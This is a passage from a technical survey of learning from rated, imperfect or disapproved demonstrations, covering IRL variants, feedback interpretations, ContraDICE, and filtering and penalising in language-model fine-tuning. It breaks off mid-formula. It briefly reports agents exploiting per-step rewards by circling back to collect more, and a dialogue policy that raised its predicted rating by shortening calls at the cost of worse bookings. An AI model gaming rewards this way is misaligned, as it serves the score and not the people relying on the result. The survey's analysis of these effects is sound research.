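Burchfiel and colleagues tested DM-IRL on a satellite image divided into 1,350 squares. They assigned each square a true reward by hand, from 10 for road to −10 for trees. A program, rather than a person, scored every trip by adding up these rewards and adding noise. They measured performance as the value of the learned policy as a fraction of the best possible value.

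With five terrain features and 30 random trips, the learned policy averaged over 0.8 even when the program had to round its scores to five levels. With errors of up to 100% in each score, it reached almost 0.8 after only 9 trips. In a harder version with about 63,000 image features, Burchfiel and colleagues used LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero. The resulting policy exceeded 0.88 after 30 trips with exact scores. It still performed well with errors of up to about 12%, but was noticeably worse with larger errors.

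These fractions are less impressive than they sound because Burchfiel and colleagues shifted the rewards so that trees, the lowest, were worth 0, grass 11 and road 20. A robot that always stayed on grass would score at least 0.55. Still, learning anything useful from 9 random trips with badly wrong scores is a good result. Five levels is also about what a star rating offers, although the errors here were as likely to raise a score as to lower it.

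El Asri and colleagues ran similar tests on small random decision problems with 100 states, and also compared SBIRL with two standard IRL methods, Projection and SCIRL. They made the demonstrator act optimally in some states and randomly in the rest. With 300 trajectories, Projection matched SBIRL once the demonstrator acted optimally in about 60% of states, and SCIRL did so at about 40%. With 500 trajectories, these thresholds rose to 80% and 55%. Scoring was therefore more worthwhile when the demonstrations were poor.

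In their other test, El Asri and colleagues started with 1,734 conversations between real users and an automated appointment-booking system, each rated by the user from 1 to 10. They fitted a model to predict these ratings from the number of turns, speech-recognition failures, recognition confidence and whether the task succeeded. They then used the model to score simulated conversations, and SBIRL learned a reward function from those scores.

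| Policy | Predicted rating | Turns per conversation | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 8.27 | 6.5 | 0.88 |
| SBIRL, 1,500 conversations | 8.45 | 4.8 | 0.79 |

The learned policy got a higher predicted rating by keeping conversations shorter, but the appointments it booked were less suitable. El Asri and colleagues regard this as a better compromise, because conversation length is known to affect satisfaction. But no user ever rated the new policy, and the original ratings may have undervalued the appointment itself. The users were booking from a calendar as part of a study, so a long conversation took up their time, but an inconvenient slot presumably didn't affect them. In the terms of the delivery driver's example, their stated approval was real, but they didn't have to live with the outcome. Someone who had to turn up to the appointment might rate the same conversation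 differently.

### Adding good/bad feedback to demonstrations

Scoring whole trips on a consistent scale is hard, but most people can say "good" or "bad" as they watch. *Learning from Demonstrations and Human Evaluative Feedbacks* (Araabi, Nili Ahmadabadi and colleagues, 2020) combines this feedback with a few imperfect demonstrations. The learner gets an initial policy from a teacher's demonstrations, then acts on its own while the teacher labels its behaviour good or bad. It treats the labelled experiences as new demonstrations and revises its estimate of the reward function by solving a single optimisation problem, which allows for inconsistent demonstrations and mistaken labels.

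The good/bad feedback covers situations that the learner gets into through its own mistakes, which demonstrations can miss because they cover only the situations the teacher happened to visit. Both signals go into one reward function, so a "bad" label at one junction can change what the car does at similar junctions.

Araabi and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, on simulated driving in which people interacted with the learner, and on a real mobile robot. They report that it learned much better where standard IRL failed and where learning from feedback alone had high regret (lost a lot of reward along the way). It also worked with demonstrations and feedback of varying quality. Ezzeddine, Mourad and colleagues (2018), an overlapping group, had earlier combined the same two signals through IRL and Bayesian policy improvement in *Combination of learning from non-optimal demonstrations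 and feedbacks using inverse reinforcement learning*.

GAIL, an adversarial imitation method, seldom surpasses its demonstrators, so *GAN-Based Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration and Human* (2021) uses a similar hybrid that combines GAIL with human evaluative feedback.

### What "good" means to the learner

A learner that hears "good" has to turn the word into something it can calculate with, and researchers disagree about what that should be. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *APPLE*, a method for choosing a robot's navigation settings, set out how earlier systems interpret feedback. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, add an account from psychology. The main interpretations are:

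- **Reward:** "good" is worth points, and the agent tries to accumulate as many as it can.
- **Value:** "good" predicts how well things will turn out if the agent takes this action and afterwards behaves as the teacher wants. This is how Wang and colleagues read TAMER, a framework by Knox.
- **Advantage:** "good" means better than what the agent currently tends to do. COACH, a framework by MacGlashan and colleagues, takes this view.
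- **Message:** "good" is something a teacher communicates, and the learner should work out why the teacher gave it.

Treating approval as reward can produce very bad behavior. If a car earns 0.9 points for every full stop, it can earn more by circling the block and stopping at the same sign again. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle. Under the value interpretation, the car only compares the ratings of the available actions, so it chooses a full stop, rated 0.9, over an alternative rated 0.3, stops once and drives on.

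Ho and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which people made this mistake. Participants used rewards and punishments to train a virtual dog to follow a path to a goal while avoiding certain areas. Nearly all of them rewarded the dog for each step along the path as well as for reaching the goal. Some of the dogs ran standard reinforcement learning algorithms, so they went back to an earlier part of the path to collect more rewards. The participants kept rewarding the steps in a way the dogs could exploit. Their feedback made sense as an evaluation of each step, but not as a reward for the dog to maximize.

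DM-IRL avoids reward cycles if the judge scores the whole trip, because a trip that circles the block would presumably get a low score. But a designer who adds up ratings of single actions to score a trip assumes that people give additive rewards, and the virtual-dog experiment suggests that they don't.

Under the advantage interpretation, the same action can be good or bad depending on how the learner currently behaves. Suppose that driving straight through a stop sign at full speed has a value of −10, rolling through −4 and stopping 0. A beginner that drives straight through 80% of the time and rolls 20% of the time has an average value of −8.8. Rolling is 4.8 better than this average, so the teacher says "good". Later, the learner stops 80% of the time and rolls 20% of the time, which raises its average to −0.8. Rolling is now 3.2 worse than average, so the teacher says "bad". The two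 labels would contradict each other if the learner treated them as fixed facts about rolling.

Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, note that the COACH work includes evidence that people give feedback of this kind. Teachers ordinarily encourage beginners for partial improvements, but someone rating recorded demonstrations has no learner to encourage. A rater might instead compare each clip with ordinary driving. A rolled stop at a junction where most people roll could then get a rating close to neutral, which would look like approval in the data but mean only "about as good as usual".

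Wang and colleagues chose the value interpretation for APPLE. Their robot predicts what feedback a person would give to each group of navigation settings and uses the one with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future feedback, because the researchers assume the person has already taken the consequences into account. In simulated and physical tests, this beat the default settings and even some settings the robot had learned from people taking over the controls. The feedback in the simulated tests came from a program. They also found that APPLE typically couldn't learn unless it started with a reasonably good set of options.

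Ho and colleagues go further and treat feedback as communication. In one of their examples, a toddler climbs onto a chair to reach a shiny object on the kitchen counter, and his mother scolds him because she knows it is a butcher's knife. If he only associates the scolding with the chair, he may look for another way up. If he asks himself why she scolded him, he can infer that the counter and the shiny object are off limits too. This view also explains why lessons last after the teacher leaves. Someone who shares toys only to earn praise should stop sharing when the praise ends, but someone who took the praise to mean that sharing is worthwhile has no reason to stop.

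The evidence for this appealing account of how people learn is mostly indirect. The virtual-dog experiment concerned how people teach, and many of the studies of learning that Ho and colleagues cite concern children's imitation. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested the abilities this account requires with evaluative feedback. A learner that tries to infer the teacher's reasons also needs a model of the teacher, and it could infer the wrong reasons. A teacher might give a rolled stop a low rating because it is dangerous, because it is illegal, or because their employer will read the form, and these reasons call for different behaviour.

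### Teaching a robot to respect prohibited rooms

The study by Hsiung and colleagues, presented at a 2022 conference on human–robot interaction, comes closest to teaching norms. One co-author, Malle, had earlier set out requirements for norm-competent agents. The robot has to reach a goal on a 5-by-10 grid without entering prohibited cells. Colours mark the kinds of cell, and the robot has to learn the reward for each of five colours.

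A teacher can name the correct action or score the action that the robot just took. An instruction leads the robot to adjust its reward weights so that its policy would be more likely to take the named action. For a score f on action a in situation s, it adjusts the weights to increase

f × log π(a|s).

A positive score makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. After each change, the robot recalculates its whole policy from the new weights. One negative score for entering a prohibited cell can therefore keep the robot away from every cell of that colour.

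Hsiung and colleagues compared several styles of teaching. Some simulated teachers gave advantage scores, judging the robot's current policy by its long-term consequences. With these teachers, far-sighted robots, which gave a lot of weight to the future, reached the goal but often broke the rules, while short-sighted robots rarely did either. Other teachers judged only the latest action, assuming that the robot would behave perfectly from then on, and added a penalty for any immediate violation. This worked much better, with far-sighted robots reaching the goal and violations staying low.

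The robot treats feedback as the immediate consequence of its latest action, so it unsurprisingly did better with teachers who meant it that way. The result is evidence that teacher and learner need to agree on what a score means, not that advantage scores are a poor way to teach. If people naturally give advantage scores, as the COACH work suggests, this robot would misinterpret their feedback.

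Mixing instructions with scores also worked well. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more scoring tended to help the robot reach the goal. A mix of 70% instruction and 30% scoring appeared to be the best compromise. Earlier studies by Chi and Malle had found that most people who trained an agent to behave appropriately in a medical setting chose to use both instruction and scoring. But all the teachers in the grid experiment were programs with a fixed standard for what the robot should do. Hsiung and colleagues point out that people often disagree about norms, and suggest that a robot might have to ask people to clarify or resolve the disagreement.

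### Saying how far each demonstrator is from the best

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask for a different kind of judgement. Instead of scoring trips, someone states an upper limit ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal behaviour. Each limit rules out some reward functions. If r is a candidate reward, it survives only if, for every demonstrator,

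(best possible total under r) − (demonstrator's total under r) ≤ ε.

The learner keeps the rewards that satisfy all these constraints. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and recording the same behaviour more times has no effect. Kim and colleagues designed the method partly to avoid IRL's usual tendency to reward whatever is most common. They also construct cases in which two established approaches, one based on maximum-entropy IRL and one on rankings, always choose a reward that is wrong by a fixed margin, while the error bound for the new method can be as small as desired.

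They prove that the method can recover suitable rewards even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrators' limitations are varied enough to rule out the wrong rewards. This requires that the stated limits don't exclude the true reward. Their experiments, in a grid world and in fine-tuning a language model, were consistent with the theory.

Suppose the rewards for stopping and rolling at a single stop sign add up to 1. If a judge declares a driver who always stops to be optimal, the reward for stopping must be at least 0.5. Both rewards could still be exactly 0.5, which would give the car no reason to stop. Kim and colleagues recognise this ambiguity and propose extra rules for choosing among the rewards that fit the judgement.

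A limit of this kind also sets only a maximum on how bad a demonstrator is. If the judge says that a driver who always rolls is at most 0.6 short of the best, the reward for stopping can't exceed 0.8. If the judge raises the limit to 1 because the driver is terrible, the constraint disappears. So a strongly disapproved demonstration has hardly any influence on the reward, though a designer might want it to count as evidence against rolling.

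## Penalising disapproved demonstrations instead of only downweighting them

No non-negative weight can make a demonstration count against the action it shows. Suppose that every driver recorded at a remote junction rolls through the stop sign, raters give the clips 0.3, and the designer uses the ratings as weights. A car trained on these clips still rolls through every time, because it has nothing else to copy. Weights of 0.01 would give the same result. At a weight of zero, the clips drop out, and the car's behaviour at the junction depends on its training at other junctions.

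Penalising is meant to supply that reason. The obvious method fails, and the methods that work are more like weighting than they first appear.

### Why a minus sign isn't enough

The obvious way is to let the weights go negative. Doubling each rating and subtracting 1 gives a rolled stop −0.4 and a full stop +0.8. At the quiet junction, where 70% of drivers roll, the cloning loss (the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible) is then

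0.28 log p − 0.24 log(1 − p),

where p is the probability of rolling. At p = 1% the loss is about −1.29. At p = 0.01% it is about −2.58, and every further hundredfold cut in p takes off another 1.29. The loss has no lowest value, so training never reaches a natural end.

That would be harmless if the car had only this one decision to make, since it would never roll. But a policy is usually a neural network that uses the same parameters in every situation. An approved demonstration changes the network less as the network learns to reproduce it, but a disapproved one keeps changing it almost as strongly as before, even when the behaviour's probability is already negligible. These continued changes can damage everything else the network has learned. Also, nobody stopped at the remote junction, so the loss favours every alternative to rolling equally, including driving through at full speed.

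In *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) trained simulated bodies to stand, walk and run. When the agents learned only from rejected actions, with nothing to keep them near an earlier policy, their performance could quickly collapse.

### Matching successes and differing from failures

An earlier method avoids the runaway loss by putting the penalty in the reward function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) starts from a set of successful demonstrations and a set of failed ones. Like the score-based methods, it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. It looks for a policy whose average feature totals match those of the successes and differ from those of the failures, and which is otherwise as random as possible.

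Each feature gets two weights, which the method adds together. It adjusts one of them gradually until the agent's total matches the successes. The other has a formula:

w_F = (agent's average total − failures' average total) / λ

If the failed trips average one rolling stop and the agent currently averages 0.4, then with λ = 2, w_F is −0.3 and the agent loses 0.3 points for each rolling stop. With λ = 0.5, it loses 1.2. The penalty stays finite because a trip contains a limited number of stop signs. Training starts with a large λ, so the failures have almost no effect at first, and then lowers it step by step to a fixed minimum. Without this schedule, the weights can swing back and forth.

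The formula rewards a difference in either direction. If the agent averaged 1.5 rolling stops, w_F would be positive and would reward it for making more of them. Only the requirement to match the successes would counteract that.

Failures can show how bad a mistake is, which successes alone may not. A driver who always stops, for example, gives no evidence about whether rolling through is slightly worse or disastrous. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, prove a version of this. They construct a problem in which the expert's behaviour fits a reward function that values two bad policies equally, although one is far worse. Shiarlis and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulation where a robot had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. Ordinary IRL learned a reward that was flat around the obstacle, while the version with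 failures learned that the area was bad.

Shiarlis and colleagues also tested their method on social norms. An expert steered a telepresence robot towards a person to talk to, while avoiding someone else in a socially appropriate way, which gave 47 successful trajectories. For safety, the 59 failures came from a simulator, where the driver deliberately broke the norms by running into people, following them or standing next to them. Nobody knew the true reward function, so they ran ordinary IRL on each set, treated the two results as the truth and generated new demonstrations from them. Their method did substantially better than ordinary IRL by the good reward function and about the same by the bad one. Learning from the failures helped the robot do the right thing but didn't make it any better at avoiding the wrong thing. They suggest that imitating the good behaviour was already enough for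 that.

These failures were very clear. Someone staged each one, and running into a person looks nothing like a polite approach. A rolled stop looks much more like a full one, and it usually happens during an otherwise good drive. Shiarlis and colleagues recognise that when a trajectory fails, it is unclear whether all of it was wrong or only one feature. In their method, failures should have little influence on the features where they agree with successes. A simulation in which the failures also reached the target supported this.

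### Subtracting one divergence from another

Later methods compare whole distributions of behaviour. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) trains an agent to behave as differently as possible from a set of undesirable demonstrations, with the help of a much larger unlabelled set. An earlier method, SafeDICE, mixes the two sets, gives the undesirable one a negative weight and imitates the result. Hoang et al. criticise this because the mixture may not be worth imitating if the unlabelled set is poor. But UNIQ's own objective is neither convex nor concave, so training is not guaranteed to find the best solution, and the method has no set of approved demonstrations to imitate.

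An overlapping group added the approved demonstrations a year later. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, call their method ContraDICE. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

This is zero when p and q are the same, and it grows as p puts probability where q has little. Write d for the agent's distribution of state-action pairs, d_G for that of the good demonstrations and d_B for that of the bad ones. The agent minimises

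KL(d‖d_G) − α KL(d‖d_B).

The first term pulls it towards the good demonstrations and the second pushes it away from the bad ones, with a strength set by α. (This α is unrelated to the one in Wu and colleagues' formula, which was the fraction of optimal data.)

The objective is convex, or bowl-shaped, when α is at most 1, so training can't get stuck in the wrong minimum. A difference of two convex functions isn't always convex, but here both divergences contain the term Σ d log d, so subtracting leaves (1 − α) Σ d log d plus terms proportional to d. At α = 1 only the proportional terms remain, and the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward. Above 1 the objective is concave. Hoang and colleagues also show that other common divergences lack this property.

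The stop sign shows what the objective does. With only one situation, d is just the policy π, and the agent minimises

Σ π(a) [(1 − α) log π(a) − log g(a) + α log b(a)],

where g and b are the good and bad distributions over actions. Every term contains π(a), the agent's own probability of taking the action. The term for rolling therefore shrinks to zero as rolling disappears, instead of falling forever as the cloning loss did. Setting the slopes equal for all actions gives

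(1 − α) log π(a) = log g(a) − α log b(a) + constant,

and therefore

π(a) ∝ (g(a)/b(a)^α)^(1/(1−α)).

Ratings can supply both distributions. Weighting each recording by its rating gives g, which is 43.75% rolling, as before. Weighting each recording by one minus its rating gives b. Rolled stops then have a total weight of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and full stops 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so b is about 94.2% rolling. With α = 0.5 the formula becomes g²/b, which is 0.203 for rolling and 5.484 for stopping, so the car rolls 3.6% of the time.

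This is a big improvement on weighting by the ratings alone, but in a single situation this kind of penalty still amounts to giving each demonstration a non-negative weight. Both distributions come from the same recordings, and substituting them into the formula gives ordinary weighted cloning with a weight that rises much more steeply with the rating. For α = 0.5, the weight is r²/(1 − r), where r is the rating. A full stop gets 8.1 and a rolled one about 0.129, so full stops count 63 times as heavily, compared with three times under the ratings alone.

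It also keeps one of weighting's faults, which is that the car's behaviour still depends on the share of drivers who roll. If only 0.5% of drivers stopped, the car would roll about 76% of the time. At the remote junction, where g contains no full stops, the car would roll every time. It can only learn to stop there from approved demonstrations at other junctions, and only if its network represents the junctions as similar.

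### From the objective to an algorithm

Over a whole drive, penalising can do something that raw ratings used as weights can't. ContraDICE learns entirely from recordings: a few good demonstrations, a few bad ones and a large unlabelled set. Write d_U for the distribution in the good and unlabelled recordings together. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to tell the good demonstrations from this combined set, and another to tell the bad ones from it. Their outputs give estimates of d_G/d_U and d_B/d_U for each state-action pair.
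2. Give each pair the score Ψ = log(d_G/d_U) − α log(d_B/d_U), which is high for behaviour typical of the good demonstrations and low for behaviour typical of the bad ones.
3. Use these scores to learn Q(s, a), an estimate of how well things will go in the long run after action a in situation s.
4. Clone the combined set, with weights that grow exponentially with Q.

The weights in the last step are never negative. By then, the bad demonstrations have already had their effect through Ψ and Q. Suppose a car approaches the junction too fast to stop. No rater objected to the approach, but it leads to a rolled stop, so Q can be low for the approach too.

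For most of the 18 test datasets, the good set was a single expert trajectory. Eight datasets involved simulated bodies that walk, run or hop, with 10 bad trajectories each. Another eight involved a robotic hand and two involved a robot in a kitchen, with 25 bad trajectories each. Hoang and colleagues scaled the scores so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

| Method | Uses bad demonstrations | Average score |
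|---|---|---|
| ContraDICE | Yes | 94.1 |
| ContraDICE with α = 0 | No | 78.8 |
| ReCOIL, the best earlier method | No | 56.6 |
| SafeDICE | Yes | 19.5 |

Comparing the top two rows isolates the effect of the bad demonstrations, which raised the average score on all 18 datasets. The gains varied widely. On the task where the hand had to move an object to a target, the score with a weak unlabelled set rose from 34.5 to 92.1. On one of the door-opening datasets, it rose only from 104.7 to 105.0. Hoang and colleagues estimate that two to five bad trajectories were worth about one good one.

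The ContraDICE experiments used a different α for different datasets, from 0.2 to 0.8. If these values were picked by their results, ContraDICE could hardly do worse than the version with α fixed at 0, so the true benefit is probably a bit smaller than reported. An adapted version with α of 1 or more did not perform well overall.

A more serious limit for approval ratings is that the bad demonstrations in the walking and running tasks came from random or half-trained policies, so "bad" meant incompetent. The labels were also reliable, and Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that well-labelled demonstrations may not be available in practice.

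Abdolmaleki and colleagues found an even larger effect on a task in which a simulated robot stacks objects. Their method raises the probability of accepted actions, lowers that of rejected ones and keeps the policy close to a reference policy. Cloning all the data earned an average reward of 24, and learning only from accepted actions earned 27. Cloning combined with a penalty on rejected actions earned 77, and the full method earned 93. They say they built the dataset to make the effect strong. The accept and reject labels also came from a learned estimate of value, not from raters.

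Penalising seems to help most when good demonstrations are scarce. On the walking and running tasks, Hoang and colleagues found that ILID, which discards recordings that don't connect to the good ones, could beat their method without using bad data once it had enough expert trajectories. They suggest people with plenty of good data may prefer methods like ILID. A company with millions of hours of driving might have enough good data for most manoeuvres, though apparently not for full stops.

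### Filtering and penalising compared

*Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning* (Bu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches directly. People controlled a simulated robot arm by hand to grasp an object. The researchers sorted the recordings into 30 fast ones, 30 slow ones and 30 in which the person ran out of time.

A formula then gave each step of each recording a confidence score based on the angle between the gripper's movement and a straight line to the object. Steps that pointed too far away from the object counted as noise. One version of the method, which Bu and colleagues call filtering, gave noisy steps a weight of zero and weighted the other steps by their scores. The other version, like Wu and colleagues' IC-GAIL, assumed that the agent's behaviour was mixed with the noise, which gave noisy steps a negative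 reward.

Penalising raised the success rate by an average of 40.3 percentage points over a baseline without scores, compared with 30.1 for filtering. Bu and colleagues also concluded that penalising was closer to human intent, which they measured in three ways:

- **Reward and length:** They took a short demonstration to be a good one, and checked whether the learned reward function gave short demonstrations more reward in total. The correlation between reward and length was −0.92 with penalising and +0.46 with filtering.
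- **Time:** The robot needed 178 seconds for 100 attempts with penalising and 255 seconds with filtering.
- **Touching the table:** The demonstrators had instructions not to touch the table. The robot touched it 8 times with penalising and 17 times with filtering.

The correlation is the least convincing of these, although the gap is huge. A long demonstration usually contains more noisy steps, and if each of those has a negative reward, the total will fall with length almost automatically. The table is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the scores. Some of the difference in touches may reflect speed, since a robot that finishes sooner has less time to touch anything. At the filtering robot's rate of contact, 178 seconds would have produced about 12 touches, so the observed 8 is still a modest improvement, though the numbers are small.

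In theory, both versions have the same target policy because they follow from the same definition of the score, so penalising seems to help by learning better from limited data. Humans provided the demonstrations, but nobody rated them. "Intent" meant grasping the object quickly and not touching the table, which is very different from what a community approves of.

### When the disapproval is mistaken

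Suppose that 10% of drivers pass a cyclist by crossing the centre line to leave more room, while the other 90% wait behind. Well-informed raters would give both 0.9, and the car would overtake 10% of the time. But the cyclist is hard to see in the clips, so the raters think the driver has drifted out of the lane, and give overtaking 0.3. The rolled stop also has a rating of 0.3, and deserves it. The formula above gives these results:

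| α | Rolls through the stop sign | Overtakes the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (weighting only) | 43.75% | 3.6% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

Weighting alone cuts the overtaking by almost two thirds. With α = 0.5, the car almost never overtakes. A small α limits the damage from mistaken ratings, but it also weakens justified disapproval, because the method treats a mistaken 0.3 the same as a justified one. Designers should therefore choose α based on how far they trust the low ratings. In this example, the effects of the values that Hoang and colleagues used, with labels they could trust, range from mild discouragement to a near-total ban.

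Steeper weights also exaggerate small differences among high ratings. With α = 0.5, a behaviour rated 0.99 counts about 12 times as heavily as one rated 0.9, and a rating of exactly 1 makes the weight infinite. If everyone gives one acceptable manoeuvre the highest rating and nearly everyone gives it to another, the car will only use the first. A designer who rescales star ratings to between 0 and 1 would have to keep them away from 0 and 1 themselves.

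Some experimental evidence suggests that wrong labels hurt. When Bu and colleagues set the permitted angle to only 10 degrees, some good steps counted as noise, and they report that this harmed the penalising version. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) describes a similar problem in a method that compares the teacher's action with sampled alternatives and treats all the alternatives as bad, which can penalise valid actions too heavily. A rater's low score at least reflects a judgement about the action. But raters may well mark down a manoeuvre because it is unfamiliar, and a penalty would then make it even rarer.

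Rating whole clips causes another kind of mistake. A ten-minute drive with one rolled stop might get a low rating, which puts nearly ten minutes of good driving among the bad demonstrations. Much of this should do little harm, because keeping to the lane is as common in the good clips as in the bad ones, so its score Ψ stays near zero. Good responses to rare events are more likely to be misclassified. If the same driver pulled over for an ambulance, and no approved clip contains an ambulance, the classifier is likely to treat pulling over as typical of bad driving.

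Labels for single steps would avoid this. Bu and colleagues could produce them only because straight-line movement is easy to compute, and they consider it impractical for people to assess every data point. A less laborious compromise might be to ask raters to mark the moment they object to and penalise only the few seconds around it. The same problem arises with written answers, since the optional penalty on failed answers in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a single weight to each whole answer.

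A reference policy protects in a different way, by limiting how far any penalty can move the agent. Abdolmaleki and colleagues set the strength of this restraint with a number β. Suppose the reference is a plain clone of the drivers, and a clip's chance of rejection is one minus its rating r. If the car learns only from rejections, the restraint and the penalty combine to give each action a weight of β − (1 − r). With β = 1 this is just the rating, and the car again rolls 43.75% of the time. With β = 0.8 the weights are 0.1 for rolling and 0.7 for stopping, which cuts rolling to 25%. At β = 0.7 the car never rolls, and below that the weight for rolling is negative and the runaway loss returns. So β must be at least as large as the highest chance of rejection. In their experiments, which scale β differently, agents that learned only from rejections needed a β above 1 to learn well.

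The reference policy doesn't distinguish mistaken low ratings from correct ones either. With β = 0.8, the car overtakes the cyclist only 1.6% of the time. If the reference is cloned from human behaviour, a stronger restraint also brings back more of the habits the ratings were supposed to correct.

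## Fine-tuning language models on rated examples

A language model learns from text much as the cloned car learns from recordings. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge body of human writing, so it also learns to produce the kinds of writing that people condemn. Making the model bigger does little to prevent this. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) tested several sizes of Google's dialogue model before any training on ratings. Raters judged 84.8% of the replies safe when the model had 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 88% when it had 137 billion. The researchers expected this because the text the model imitates contains both safe and unsafe writing.

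Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. At this stage they can filter, reweight or penalise written answers, as a car's designer could with clips of driving.

### Filtering: LaMDA and FeedME

Google's raters scored LaMDA's own replies, and Google used those scores to filter human conversations. To rate quality, crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with the model, and five other workers answered up to three questions about whether each reply made sense, was specific, and was interesting. A reply counted as sensible if at least three of the five said it made sense.

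To collect safety data, workers held another 8,000 conversations and deliberately tried to provoke the model in some of them. Three raters from a US pool of 116 then checked each reply against a list of rules. A reply counted as safe if, for every rule, at least two raters said the reply did not break it. Of 48,348 replies, 41,810 were labeled safe.

Google trained the model to predict these labels and used the predictions to score 2.5 million turns of dialogue from its original training data. The filter kept 800,000 turns, and Google fine-tuned the model on those. For the largest model, the share of replies that passed each test changed as follows:

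| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 88.0% | 94.6% |
| Sensible | 80.2% | 92.8% |
| Specific | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 23.2% |

Unsafe replies fell by more than half in conversations meant to provoke them. In one of the paper's selected examples, a user asked which essential oils to take for a kidney infection. The original model answered "Uranium", while the final model told the user to see a doctor.

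Filtering the training data explains only part of LaMDA's improvement. To reply to a user, LaMDA also generated several candidates, discarded those with low predicted safety, and sent the one with the highest predicted quality. Thoppilan and colleagues report only the combined effect of this selection and the filtered data, so either could account for most of the improvement.

Predicting the labels, rather than using the votes directly, reduces the effect of chance in the votes. Suppose each rater independently approves of a rolled stop with probability 0.3 and a full stop with probability 0.9. A majority of five will approve about 16% of rolled stops and 99% of full ones. If the designer keeps only the clips that won a majority, the clone still rolls through about 28% of the time, because some rolled stops won a majority by chance. A classifier trained on the votes would predict that raters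 usually disapprove of rolled stops, so a threshold of one half would remove them all.

However, the labels mostly record how raters applied Google's rules rather than what they themselves approved of. The rules forbade financial advice, content that promotes alcohol, and opinions likely to cause strong disagreement. A rater who saw nothing wrong with recommending a wine would still have had to mark it as a violation. The delivery driver's 0.3 similarly recorded what she thought a careful employee would say. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the rules for American society and did not examine patterns of disagreement between raters.

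OpenAI used a stricter filter at around the same time. Its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a set of models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, labellers compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted reward. According to a footnote, the versions available to customers used a slightly different method, which OpenAI would describe later.

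OpenAI used a method called FeedME, short for "feedback made easy", which fine-tuned the models on answers written by people and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. It involved no reinforcement learning, which surprised some outside researchers. *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrects its author's earlier belief that one of these models, text-davinci-002, was trained with RLHF.

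For the original InstructGPT work, OpenAI used about 40 contractors as labellers, chosen partly for how well they handled sensitive prompts in a screening test. They preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But that InstructGPT model was trained with RLHF, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a separate measurement of FeedME's effect. Comparing text-davinci-002 with older models wouldn't isolate that effect either, because OpenAI built text-davinci-002 from a model for writing code, according to *GPT is something really wide*. In November 2022, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes as a true RLHF model.

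A filter that accepts only the top score gives lenient raters more influence. Suppose a strict labeller gives the top score of 7 to 5% of answers and a lenient one gives it to 40%. If they rate equal numbers of answers, the lenient labeller will have picked eight of every nine answers kept. The model then mostly learns the lenient labeller's preferences, unless the developer adjusts for each labeller's rating habits.

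### Weighting answers, or asking for a good one

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, set out a weighting rule for text. They want the model to give each answer a probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the answer's quality and β sets how strongly quality counts. The available answers come from some other source, so each one needs the weight

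exp(βR) / q,

where q is the probability that the source produces that answer. Dividing by q is the correction for frequency that raw ratings lack. If the ratings at the junction serve as R and β is 5, the car should roll through 4.7% of the time, however many drivers do it.

Chen and colleagues can't calculate q in practice, so they assume it is about the same for every answer and leave it out. Their justification is that the human feedback behind the answers is good. This may be reasonable for carefully revised text, but it isn't for driving. At the junction, leaving out q brings back the seven rolled stops for every three full ones, and the car rolls 10.4% of the time.

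Another approach keeps every example and puts its rating in front of it. A designer trains the model on texts that begin with "good" or "bad", then starts each real request with "good". OpenAI's announcement mentions related research that uses special markers in the text, called control tokens, for safety. LaMDA was trained on similar data but with the rating after the reply, so the model learned to judge replies rather than produce good ones on request.

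In the simplest case, conditioning on a rating gives the same result as weighting by it. If 30% of rolled stops and 90% of full stops are labelled "good", a car asked for good driving rolls through 43.75% of the time, as the weighted clone does. The advantage of conditioning is that the model still learns about language, or about driving, from the "bad" examples without taking them as the standard for its behaviour.

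### Penalising: DPO and KTO

Putting a minus sign in front of the cloning loss let it fall without limit. Two methods for language models avoid this by comparing each answer's probability with its probability under a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. The ratio m is an answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model. At the start of training, m is 1 for every answer. If the model has become half as likely to give an answer, m is 0.5.

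Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from pairs. It starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward r without moving too far from the reference. If β is the strength of that restraint, the policy that best meets this goal satisfies

m = exp(r/β) / Z,

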